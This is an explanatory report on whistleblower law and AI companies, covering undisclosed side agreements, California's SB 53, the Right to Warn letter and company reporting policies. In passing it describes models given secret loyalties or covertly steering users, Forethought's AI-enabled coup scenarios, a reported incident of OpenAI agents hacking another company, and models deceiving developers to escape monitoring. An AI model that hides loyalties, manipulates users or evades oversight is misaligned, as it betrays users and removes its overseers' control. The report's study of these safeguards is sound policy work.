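# Whistleblower protections and undisclosed agreements at AI companies

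## Side agreements and how whistleblower laws work

A whistleblower is a person inside an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger there, usually to a superior or a public authority. Laws in many countries forbid employers from punishing whistleblowers. Since 2024, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have been writing or adapting such laws for companies that develop artificial intelligence, partly because the staff of those companies often know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out.

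Insiders may know what the company has privately promised to others. A side agreement is an undisclosed arrangement between an AI developer and another party (such as a customer, an investor or a government) that changes how a model behaves or may be used, or that departs from what the developer has published. Side agreements can be harmless. For example, a hospital might arrange for a model that talks more bluntly about drug doses than the public version does, and neither side might think to announce it. Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon is a real example with much higher stakes.

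Outsiders rarely detect such arrangements. The contract is confidential, and testing the model doesn't help much because the changed version may run only for the customer who asked for it. The developer's published rules may be accurate and still omit the exception. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish any "generally applicable" restrictions on a model's use. An exception for one customer is not generally applicable, so this provision doesn't require developers to publish it. According to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026), US law also contains no broad requirement to disclose dangerous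 or deceptive model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

The research organisation Forethought points out in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that government contracts often require zero data retention. The developer then keeps no record of what the customer typed or what the model answered, so an employee may know exactly what the company promised without knowing how the agency used the model.

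### Four test cases

Many whistleblower statutes cover only reports of illegality, so they may not protect a person who reports a side agreement that breaks no law. The four hypothetical agreements below differ in whether they would break US law, though none of these assessments is certain.

In Agreement A, a retailer secretly pays a developer to have its assistant steer shoppers to the retailer's goods. This probably breaks the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, and presenting paid advice as neutral is an old form of deception. CNA's examples concern companies that misstate the safety of their systems, but the FTC's power is general. The developer could avoid the deception by telling shoppers about the payment, but then the side agreement would no longer be secret.

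Agreement B is a confidential but unclassified contract that obliges a developer to loosen a model's refusals when a government agency asks. The developer would do this by retraining the model or relaxing its safety filter, the mechanism in or around a model that makes it refuse or block certain requests. Probably no law forbids this, because developers mostly choose their own refusals and can mostly relax them for a customer. SB 53 does not cover an exception for one customer, and it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. But if the developer has told the public that no customer gets such an exception, that statement may be unlawful even though the contract isn't.

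Agreement C is the same contract, but the government has classified its terms on national security grounds, so only people with a security clearance may receive them. Classification does not make a lawful contract unlawful, so again there is probably no breach. But an employee who describes the terms to a reporter, or even to an official without the right clearance, may be committing a crime.

In Agreement D, an investor arranges for a model to covertly serve the investor's interests, against the developer's published rules. This agreement is the hardest to judge because no US statute plainly bans a hidden allegiance in a model, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists inserting one among the acts that may not be technically illegal. But published rules are also statements to customers, and the FTC could treat false ones as deception, much as it could inaccurate claims about safeguards.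 Agreement D is therefore probably open to legal challenge for misleading customers rather than for the hidden allegiance itself, and an employee who reported it would do well to describe it that way.

### Hidden loyalties and special access

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group, or one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country, a far larger concern than an investor's undue influence. Coups have always needed soldiers who obey and officials who go along. Forethought sees several ways AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to them alone. Somebody could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve an institution while working for another person's interests. Or a few executives and officials could keep the strongest AI capabilities in hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

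Agreement D is a small-scale secret loyalty, and Agreements B and C are a mild form of special access. Forethought expects heads of state to demand unrestricted models for national security and chief executives to demand them for productivity, and it thinks employees would struggle to prevent either.

Loosening a model's refusals would not lead directly to a coup, and Forethought doesn't claim that it would. All of its scenarios depend on AI much more capable than what existed when it published the report in April 2025, and the scenarios about loyalty also depend on governments and armies using such systems widely. Forethought also grants that detection methods may improve along with concealment methods. The part of its argument most relevant to whistleblowers needs fewer assumptions. Forethought judged that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent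 model unnoticed, because doing so took a lot of technical work, which would have involved colleagues who could notice it. As AI systems take over the building of AI, those potential witnesses disappear. If that is right, whistleblower protection is most valuable while people still do the work, and it becomes a weaker safeguard just as the stakes rise.

Among other remedies, Forethought recommends that developers share what their models can do, who is using them and for what, and the model spec, the document that sets out how the developer intends a model to behave. Users should always be able to read the spec of the model they are using, which would rule out Agreement D and probably Agreement A if the spec were honest. For military uses, Forethought would accept a redacted public version, provided that several independent parties see the full one: a significant number of employees, executive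 officials, legislators from all major parties, and outside experts. It describes whistleblower protection as a "failsafe" for cases where the other measures don't work.

The United States relies more heavily on whistleblowing as a failsafe. Bullock and Arnold (2025) observed in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that safety evaluations, outside audits and incident reports were mostly voluntary there. SB 53 has since changed this in part for the largest developers. The gap remains wide for government contracts, and Forethought's later piece on government deployment calls for a reform that would let whistleblowers in national security work talk to Congress.

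### The parts of a whistleblower statute

A whistleblower statute must define who is protected, what they can report, whom they can report it to, and what remedies they have if their employer retaliates. A protected disclosure is a report that meets the first three requirements, so an employee who reports the right information to the wrong person may have no claim.

No single US statute settles these points for everyone. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal protection for private employees depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report, and generally doesn't cover warnings about AI safety. The House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds also finds, in *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, that federal protection varies significantly by sector.

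California's general whistleblower law covers employees but not contractors, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, although AI companies often use contractors to probe models for dangerous behaviour. SB 53's protection for reports of danger is narrower, covering only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious safety incidents. This limit matters for side agreements because the people who know about a contract are likely to be the salespeople who negotiated it, the lawyers who drafted it and the engineers who set the model up for the customer, and many of them have no safety role. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that was still pending in November 2026 according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), would cover current and former employees and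 independent contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that even this bill would not cover researchers at outside evaluation organisations, who test a developer's models but work for somebody else.

Whistleblower laws usually protect disclosures to only a few kinds of recipients. SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, any federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The federal bill would add members of Congress. Neither includes journalists. Bullock and Arnold think it is sensible to limit protection to reports made to officials or through internal channels, since a law without limits might let a disgruntled employee give trade secrets to a competitor. Gitau and colleagues would also protect employees who go public when official channels have failed or the danger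 is imminent, but never for disclosing classified information. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes a confidential portal that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has opened for workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies. An employee who uses the portal still depends on the underlying law for protection from dismissal.

Whistleblower statutes mostly work by giving people something to claim after they suffer retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm done to them because of a protected disclosure. The federal bill would offer reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation. SB 53 lets courts award legal fees and order temporary relief while a case is running. Compensating people with money is difficult at AI companies because so much of their pay is in shares. Gitau and colleagues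 cite self-reported figures for engineers at Anthropic that put median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. They note that courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares that had not yet vested. Senior people, who are the most likely to know about a side agreement, stand to gain or lose the most from how courts settle this.

### Illegality and danger

Side agreements cause the most trouble over what a person may report. Some statutes, such as California's general law, protect only reports that an employer is breaking a law. Others also protect reports of a danger, whether or not the conduct is legal. New York's Labor Law, in the text on the New York State Senate website, covers a private employee who reasonably believes that an employer's practice "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The federal Whistleblower Protection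 Act of 1989 has a similar danger standard. *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) explains that the Act protects most federal civil service employees, so it does not protect anyone at a private AI company.

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the difference with a hypothetical. A company's own tests reveal that its new model, with a bit of coaxing, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misstates the test results in public, and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but beforehand it is highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, so an employee who quietly told a government agency might have no recourse after being fired. Under a statute that protects reports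 of danger, the employee would not have to work out whether the company had broken the law. SB 53, which California passed a few months after they wrote, might not help much here, because it protects some reports of danger but only of "catastrophic" risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage.

The phrase "substantial and specific" sets a lower standard than that. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. But it excludes vague fears, and Bullock and Arnold expect that the federal bill would not cover highly speculative future harms.

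The invented agreements fit these two kinds of statute poorly. Agreement A is probably illegal, so an illegality statute covers a report of it, but it endangers nobody's health. Agreement B is probably lawful, which leaves only a danger statute, and the employee would have to identify a particular harm that the loosened refusals make likely, not just say that the agency could do anything with the model. Agreement C has the same difficulty plus the problem of clearance. Agreement D would have to be reported as deception, since an investor's covert influence over the advice that millions of people receive can be grave without endangering health or safety. The harm that Forethought fears most, power passing quietly to a few people, is hard to describe as a danger to health or safety until very late in the process. The federal bill's list also includes national security, which might help in an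 extreme case.

### Reasonable belief and the "contributing factor"

Most whistleblower statutes protect employees who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong, because whistleblowers seldom have all the facts. The *Whistleblower Protection Act Fact Sheet* (2024), which explains the law for federal employees, describes the test as whether peers with equivalent knowledge could agree with the concern. Under that Act, the employee's motive is generally irrelevant.

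Good faith is a weaker requirement because it calls only for sincerity. LawAI found both standards in SB 53. An employee needs only good faith to use a large developer's anonymous internal channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" to have a claim for retaliation. Someone with a sincere but thinly supported worry can therefore properly use the channel, yet have no claim under that section if the company identifies them and retaliates. An engineer who correctly understands every clause of Agreement B still needs reasonable grounds to think that the agreement breaks a law or creates a danger of the kind the statute describes.

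Suppose an engineer on a developer's safety staff tells the state attorney general that the company released a model without the report that SB 53 requires. Some months later, the company fires the engineer, citing poor performance. Under SB 53, the engineer must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it was not the only or main factor. The burden then shifts to the company, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired the engineer anyway. Agreement A does not involve catastrophic risk or SB 53's publishing rules, so an engineer who reported it would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which also shifts the burden to the employer.

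The same test appears in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told a supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS fired him soon afterwards. He sued under the Act and won a jury verdict, but an appeals court threw it out because the judge had not required proof of retaliatory intent. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that a whistleblower need not prove that the employer bore any ill will (Justia, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2024).

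Murray lost again a year later. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that this let the jury find UBS liable if whistleblowing like Murray's tends to get people fired, even if it had not helped get him fired. Under the ruling, as quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), a contributing factor must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal. The court threw out his award of $903,300 and a further $1.77 million for legal bills. Other federal appeals courts have accepted the looser wording, and the Supreme Court declined to settle the matter in November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). SB 53 is a state law, so California's courts will decide for themselves what "contributing factor" means in it.

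### What a ban on retaliation leaves out

The term "whistleblower protection" often covers several different protections. A ban on retaliation limits what an employer may do to a worker, but it does not require the company to disclose anything, does not necessarily prevent a lawsuit or prosecution, and may leave workers just as afraid of a gagging contract. Each of these problems needs a separate rule.

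A duty to publish binds the company whether or not any employee speaks up. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers to publish a report with each new model. The federal bill has no such duty, which Bullock and Arnold consider an advantage because a company can comply simply by not retaliating against whistleblowers. But a duty to publish also strengthens a ban on retaliation. It makes failure to publish illegal, so an employee whose state protects only reports of illegality can report the failure. SB 53 therefore gave every employee of a frontier developer under California law, not just the safety staff, a new kind of violation to report.

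Immunity protects the speaker from being sued or prosecuted over the disclosure. Former employees may need it more than any other protection, because they have no job to lose but can still be sued for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives limited immunity from liability under trade secret law to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity suits Agreement A well. It suits Agreement B only if the employee suspects a violation, and it is no defence to a charge of leaking classified information.

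Contracts are the remaining obstacle to whistleblowing. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal specified information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise a company, even with public facts. A law can make these agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers, or it can forbid companies to impose them in the first place. The federal bill would do the first by providing that no contract may waive the rights it creates. SB 53 does the second for its covered employees, and so does the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, which prohibits any action to impede a report to the Commission, whether or not it silenced anyone.

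The difference is larger than it looks, because people still fear breaking a promise that is void. Bullock and Arnold note that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even when the company would lose, and OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements could put pressure on departing staff without being tested in court. Gitau and colleagues similarly complain that the federal bill's contract clause helps people who already know their rights and have decided to speak, while a larger group stays quiet because they believe what the NDA says. Both kinds of rule apply only to protected disclosures, so an employee who wants to report Agreement B but has no reasonable ground to call it illegal or dangerous still has to honour the NDA.

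## The Right to Warn letter and OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement with non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would have violated it, so outsiders could not tell a former employee with no complaints from one who had signed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned.

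In at least two cases, employees had only seven days to sign before the documents expired. After one person refused the first version and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and said that people who did not sign would be excluded from tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. That person would have kept the shares but might have been unable to sell them. According to the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, people who did sign became personally liable, without limit, for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation. That is one reading of the contract, and a court might have refused to enforce it.

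Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign the exit agreement. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. He could call OpenAI reckless, but if he had known of something like Agreement B, he could not have described it without breaking those obligations.

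Piper's article appeared on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Documents that leaked a few days later made it harder to believe that he had not known. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, and those papers gave OpenAI the power to cancel it. Within a week of the article, according to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI sent former staff a memo promising not to cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former staff from it, unless the clause bound both sides.

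Some former employees remained nervous. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had signed an exit agreement, said in TIME's *Two Former OpenAI Employees On the Need for Whistleblower Protections* that he might lose access to equity worth millions by giving the interview, although OpenAI had told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement.

### The letter and its four principles

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June. Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart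 Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to share what they know. Without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. The signatories wrote that whistleblower law is insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worry them "are not yet regulated".

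This was right as a general description of US law in 2024, although New York's statute already covered some reports of lawful but dangerous conduct. Kokotajlo went further in the TIME interview and said that existing protections did not apply because the industry was not really regulated. That was too strong, because an OpenAI employee who told the SEC about a fraud on investors had the same federal protection as anyone else.

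The signatories addressed AI companies rather than legislators, and asked the companies to commit to four principles. A company would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay, as OpenAI had threatened to do. It would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would also let them raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Finally, it would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

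That final commitment is conditional. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, employees should try it first. Until then, they argued, employees should stay free to go to the public.

### Side agreements under the four principles

All four principles use the term "risk-related", but the signatories did not define it. The closest they came was their opening list of dangers, which runs from entrenched inequality through "manipulation and misinformation" to human extinction. They set no threshold of severity and required no reasonable belief. The lack of limits favors employees, but it would also let a company that adopted the principles dispute almost any case.

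Agreement D fits the term best, because a model that covertly serves an investor is manipulating its users. Agreement A is also manipulation on a plain reading, though the retailer's developer would no doubt object that the signatories meant something more serious than shopping advice. Whether Agreement B counts depends on what the model would otherwise have refused. Helping an agency track political opponents creates the kind of risk the signatories feared, but giving it blunter summaries of extremist propaganda probably doesn't. Agreement C is as risk-related as Agreement B, because classifying a contract does not change what the model does.

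The commitment to open criticism is narrower in another way, because it covers concerns about a company's "technologies". An employee could describe any of the four invented agreements as a concern about technology, since each changes how a model behaves. Some side agreements would be harder to describe this way. For example, a developer might privately let one customer use the ordinary model for a purpose that the published usage policy forbids, which would change only the customer's permissions.

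The allowance for trade secrets limits the commitment more. In US law, a trade secret is roughly information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Prices and technical specifications in a contract can qualify, and a developer would argue that the customer's identity and the list of refusals relaxed for that customer do too. An engineer who relied on this commitment could say publicly that AI companies should not make secret exceptions for governments, but could not safely reveal that their own company had made one.

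An employee who wanted to reveal the agreement itself would therefore need the commitment on confidential information. Suppose a developer has adopted all four principles and then signs Agreement B, which has an ordinary clause requiring both sides to keep the terms secret. An engineer reports the contract through the anonymous process, and the board replies that it knows about the contract and approves. The signatories gave no test for whether the process has then failed. If it fails whenever nobody fixes the problem, any employee who loses an argument may publish, but if it fails only when nobody considers the report, a board that approved the deal can hardly fail at all. The difference matters because the people who receive a report about a side agreement will often be the people who made it.

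If the process failed and the engineer published the terms, the developer would have to keep its promise not to retaliate, but the promise would not bind anyone else. The agency could hold the developer responsible for the breach of confidence. A commercial customer, such as the retailer in Agreement A, might sue the engineer for revealing its trade secrets, since the federal immunity for confidential reports would not cover publication. A developer that took the principle seriously would have to warn its customers that staff might disclose terms that create a risk, and write that exception into each contract. The signatories did not ask for this, and many customers would probably refuse. Under Agreement C, the promise would protect the engineer even less, because no company can waive the criminal law on classified information.

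### The SEC complaint and Rule 21F-17

Within weeks of the letter, OpenAI whistleblowers turned to existing law. In June 2024 they filed a complaint with the SEC, which regulates the sale of shares and other investments, including those of private companies. They followed up with a letter dated 1 July to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking for swift and aggressive enforcement (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*).

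The letter to Gensler objected to four features of OpenAI's agreements with its staff. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, so an employee who told the agency that OpenAI had deceived investors would, read literally, have broken the contract. Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, so the company would learn of a planned disclosure and could block it. The agreements were themselves confidential, so an employee could not freely show a regulator the relevant clause. Employees also had to waive the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers, which are between 10 and 30 per cent of what the SEC collects in a case with more than $1 million in penalties. OpenAI had already withdrawn the exit clause by then, but the complaint also covered employment and severance agreements, as Grassley (2024),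 a Republican senator who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on 1 August.

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule bans impeding reports to the agency and expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015 against the engineering company KBR, which paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no one the warning had silenced. The consent requirement the whistleblowers described at OpenAI closely resembles KBR's.

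KBR was a listed company, but the rule applies to "any person" and the SEC has used it against private companies too. In 2022 it fined a co-founder of NS8, a private fraud-detection company, for cutting off the computer access of an employee who had raised concerns. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that let former staff report to the SEC but made them give up any reward. OpenAI's whistleblowers complained about the same waiver, so at least part of their complaint had a direct precedent. The fine would have been trivial for OpenAI, then worth some $80 billion, but an order to tell every former employee that they were free to talk to the SEC might have mattered more.

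In July 2024, The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case.

Even a complete victory would have protected only communication with the SEC about securities law, which is all Rule 21F-17 covers. The rule would help somebody report Agreement A or D if the company had misled investors about its business, but it would not help an engineer who wanted to tell Congress or a newspaper about Agreement B.

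### Objections to the letter

OpenAI responded to the Right to Warn letter by saying it already had suitable channels for raising concerns. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections* (2024) reports that the company pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. These channels hardly addressed the signatories' complaint that employees could take their concerns only to the company that might be at fault.

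Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, made a better objection. He wrote on social media that safety work there requires everyone to trust that colleagues "will keep their confidences", and that the letter had badly damaged that trust. The worry is reasonable, because managers who expect internal debates to leak may stop inviting the safety staff or stop writing their doubts down. TIME replied that the argument depends partly on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly, which the events of that spring had put in question. Saunders added that Altman had felt the need to sit on every body that might oversee him, including the board and its safety committee.

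Achiam's objection applies more strongly to public disclosure than to the other three commitments, and the signatories had partly anticipated it by asking employees to use an adequate anonymous process first. The objection is also stronger for research debates than for side agreements. A researcher who raises a tentative worry in a meeting deserves some confidentiality from colleagues, but a secret promise to a customer is a finished decision, and the public may be relying on published rules that it contradicts.

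The signatories' evidence also drew criticism. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the New York Times report. Kokotajlo had said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI staff believed contained the unreleased GPT-4, without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied it, but later in June acknowledged that a small Bing test had used an early version of the model, which supported Kokotajlo's complaint. Platformer suggested that the charges might look thin because the signatories' contracts kept them from saying more, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. The Bing complaint is also the closest the dispute came to the subject of side agreements, since it concerned a partner bypassing a safety review that the two companies had agreed between themselves.

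AI companies have made the trade secret objection mostly to legislators. According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. The letter's signatories had already accepted much of this objection, and a law that protects only reports to officials would address more of it.

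### What companies have published since

OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and it replaced the three-page text with a thirteen-page one in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers contractors as well as employees. It forbids retaliation against anyone who reports misconduct or an "AI Safety Concern", which means any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. It defines good faith as a reasonable belief. Staff may report anonymously through a hotline that the compliance team manages, and they may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first.

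Compared with the letter's principles, OpenAI's policy makes substantial progress on internal reporting but very little on public disclosure. The policy lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct. Its appendix for the European Union acknowledges that EU law sometimes protects people who go public, but the main text offers American staff nothing similar. On the page introducing the policy, OpenAI says that because of the technology's implications for national security, it still prohibits revealing trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures.

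It is also uncertain how far an employee could rely on the policy in court. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, calls it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company, but notes that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they say so, and that American employment contracts usually let a company dismiss people at will. OpenAI also "strongly" encourages staff to raise concerns internally, but the Supreme Court has held that somebody who reports only internally, and not to the SEC, has no protection from retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme.

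AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) adds that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. Most people report internally first (about 75 per cent of the SEC's successful whistleblowers did so in 2021), so the 95 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds. The two figures describe different groups and cannot be used to calculate a rate of retaliation, but they give no reason to think that internal reporting is safer.

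In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute about what staff may tell outsiders. Korbak had been the technical contact when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave was the way he communicated with METR, and Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason for her firing was access to an executive's email. OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, that the breaches went beyond work with an outside evaluator, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that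 cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs.

The public evidence does not establish who is right. METR is not a regulator or a law enforcement agency, so the policy's assurance about outside authorities probably would not have covered the researchers even if their account is true. The Right to Warn signatories had wanted companies to protect reports to independent expert organisations, but they also would have excluded trade secrets, and the design of an unreleased model is an obvious example. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a letter in which the three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, so that nobody has to guess where the limits are.

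Anthropic's narrower policy, published in December 2025, covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Other misconduct falls under policies that AIWI said were not yet public. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and quarterly updates to the board. Anthropic also promises in it that no non-disparagement clause will prevent people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. This would have ruled out the most unusual feature of OpenAI's exit agreements. Anthropic had to fix its own agreements too, and a co-founder has acknowledged that some earlier ones were unclear on this.

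Other companies had published less. AIWI says that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not released their policies by January 2026. In answers printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said that it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. The Information reports that when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

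Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's has a category for secret agreements with customers, investors or governments. But OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include "biased, or misleading outputs", under which an employee could report Agreement A or D, and insufficient safeguards against known misuse, which might cover Agreement B. However, OpenAI says a safety review is not a formal investigation and aims to establish whether the right decision makers decided on the basis of sufficient information. If senior executives had negotiated Agreement B with full knowledge of its terms, the reviewers could properly conclude that the right people had made the decision and close the matter.

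Anthropic's policy requires the executive responsible for it to review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with the policy, so an employee who learned that a major contract had skipped this review could report a breach. But the review concerns catastrophic risk, so it excludes Agreement A and probably Agreement D. Agreement B would matter only if it loosened refusals on something like biological weapons, and even then the policy allows exemptions from some safeguards for trusted users, which might well include a government agency.

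## California's SB 53

SB 53 is a state law, so companies cannot rewrite its whistleblower protections as they can their own policies. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. Its author, the California state senator Scott Wiener, had proposed a stricter bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for the new bill. Most of SB 53 concerns what AI developers must publish. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, estimate that the whistleblower provisions make up a little under a quarter of it.

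### Two tiers of protection

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, predates SB 53 and covers every industry. In the version that FindLaw reproduces, it protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information they report shows a violation of a statute or regulation. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation, so an engineer could decline to build the steering in Agreement A.

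SB 53 left section 1102.5 in place, so every employee can use that section to report a breach of SB 53. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* lists four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes injury or loss; harm from a catastrophic risk; a loss of control that injures or kills someone; and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

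It is unclear exactly who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections. LawAI explains that a broad reading would cover the whole security staff, because information security engineers help prevent theft of model weights, while a narrow reading might cover only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to qualify.

Employees outside the covered group face a further problem with secret contracts, because Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone who has breached the confidentiality of trade secrets or lawyer-client communications. A company lawyer who drafted a side agreement may therefore have no protection. If an account manager gave the state attorney general the whole contract, the developer could argue that it dismissed them for revealing prices and technical specifications, not for reporting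 a violation. The federal immunity for confidential reports would not help, because it blocks trade-secret lawsuits, not dismissals. The account manager would do better to describe how the contract affects the model and leave out the commercial detail. SB 53's section on retaliation has no trade-secret exception, so a covered employee could hand over the same document with less risk.

### Catastrophic risk

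The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as damage.

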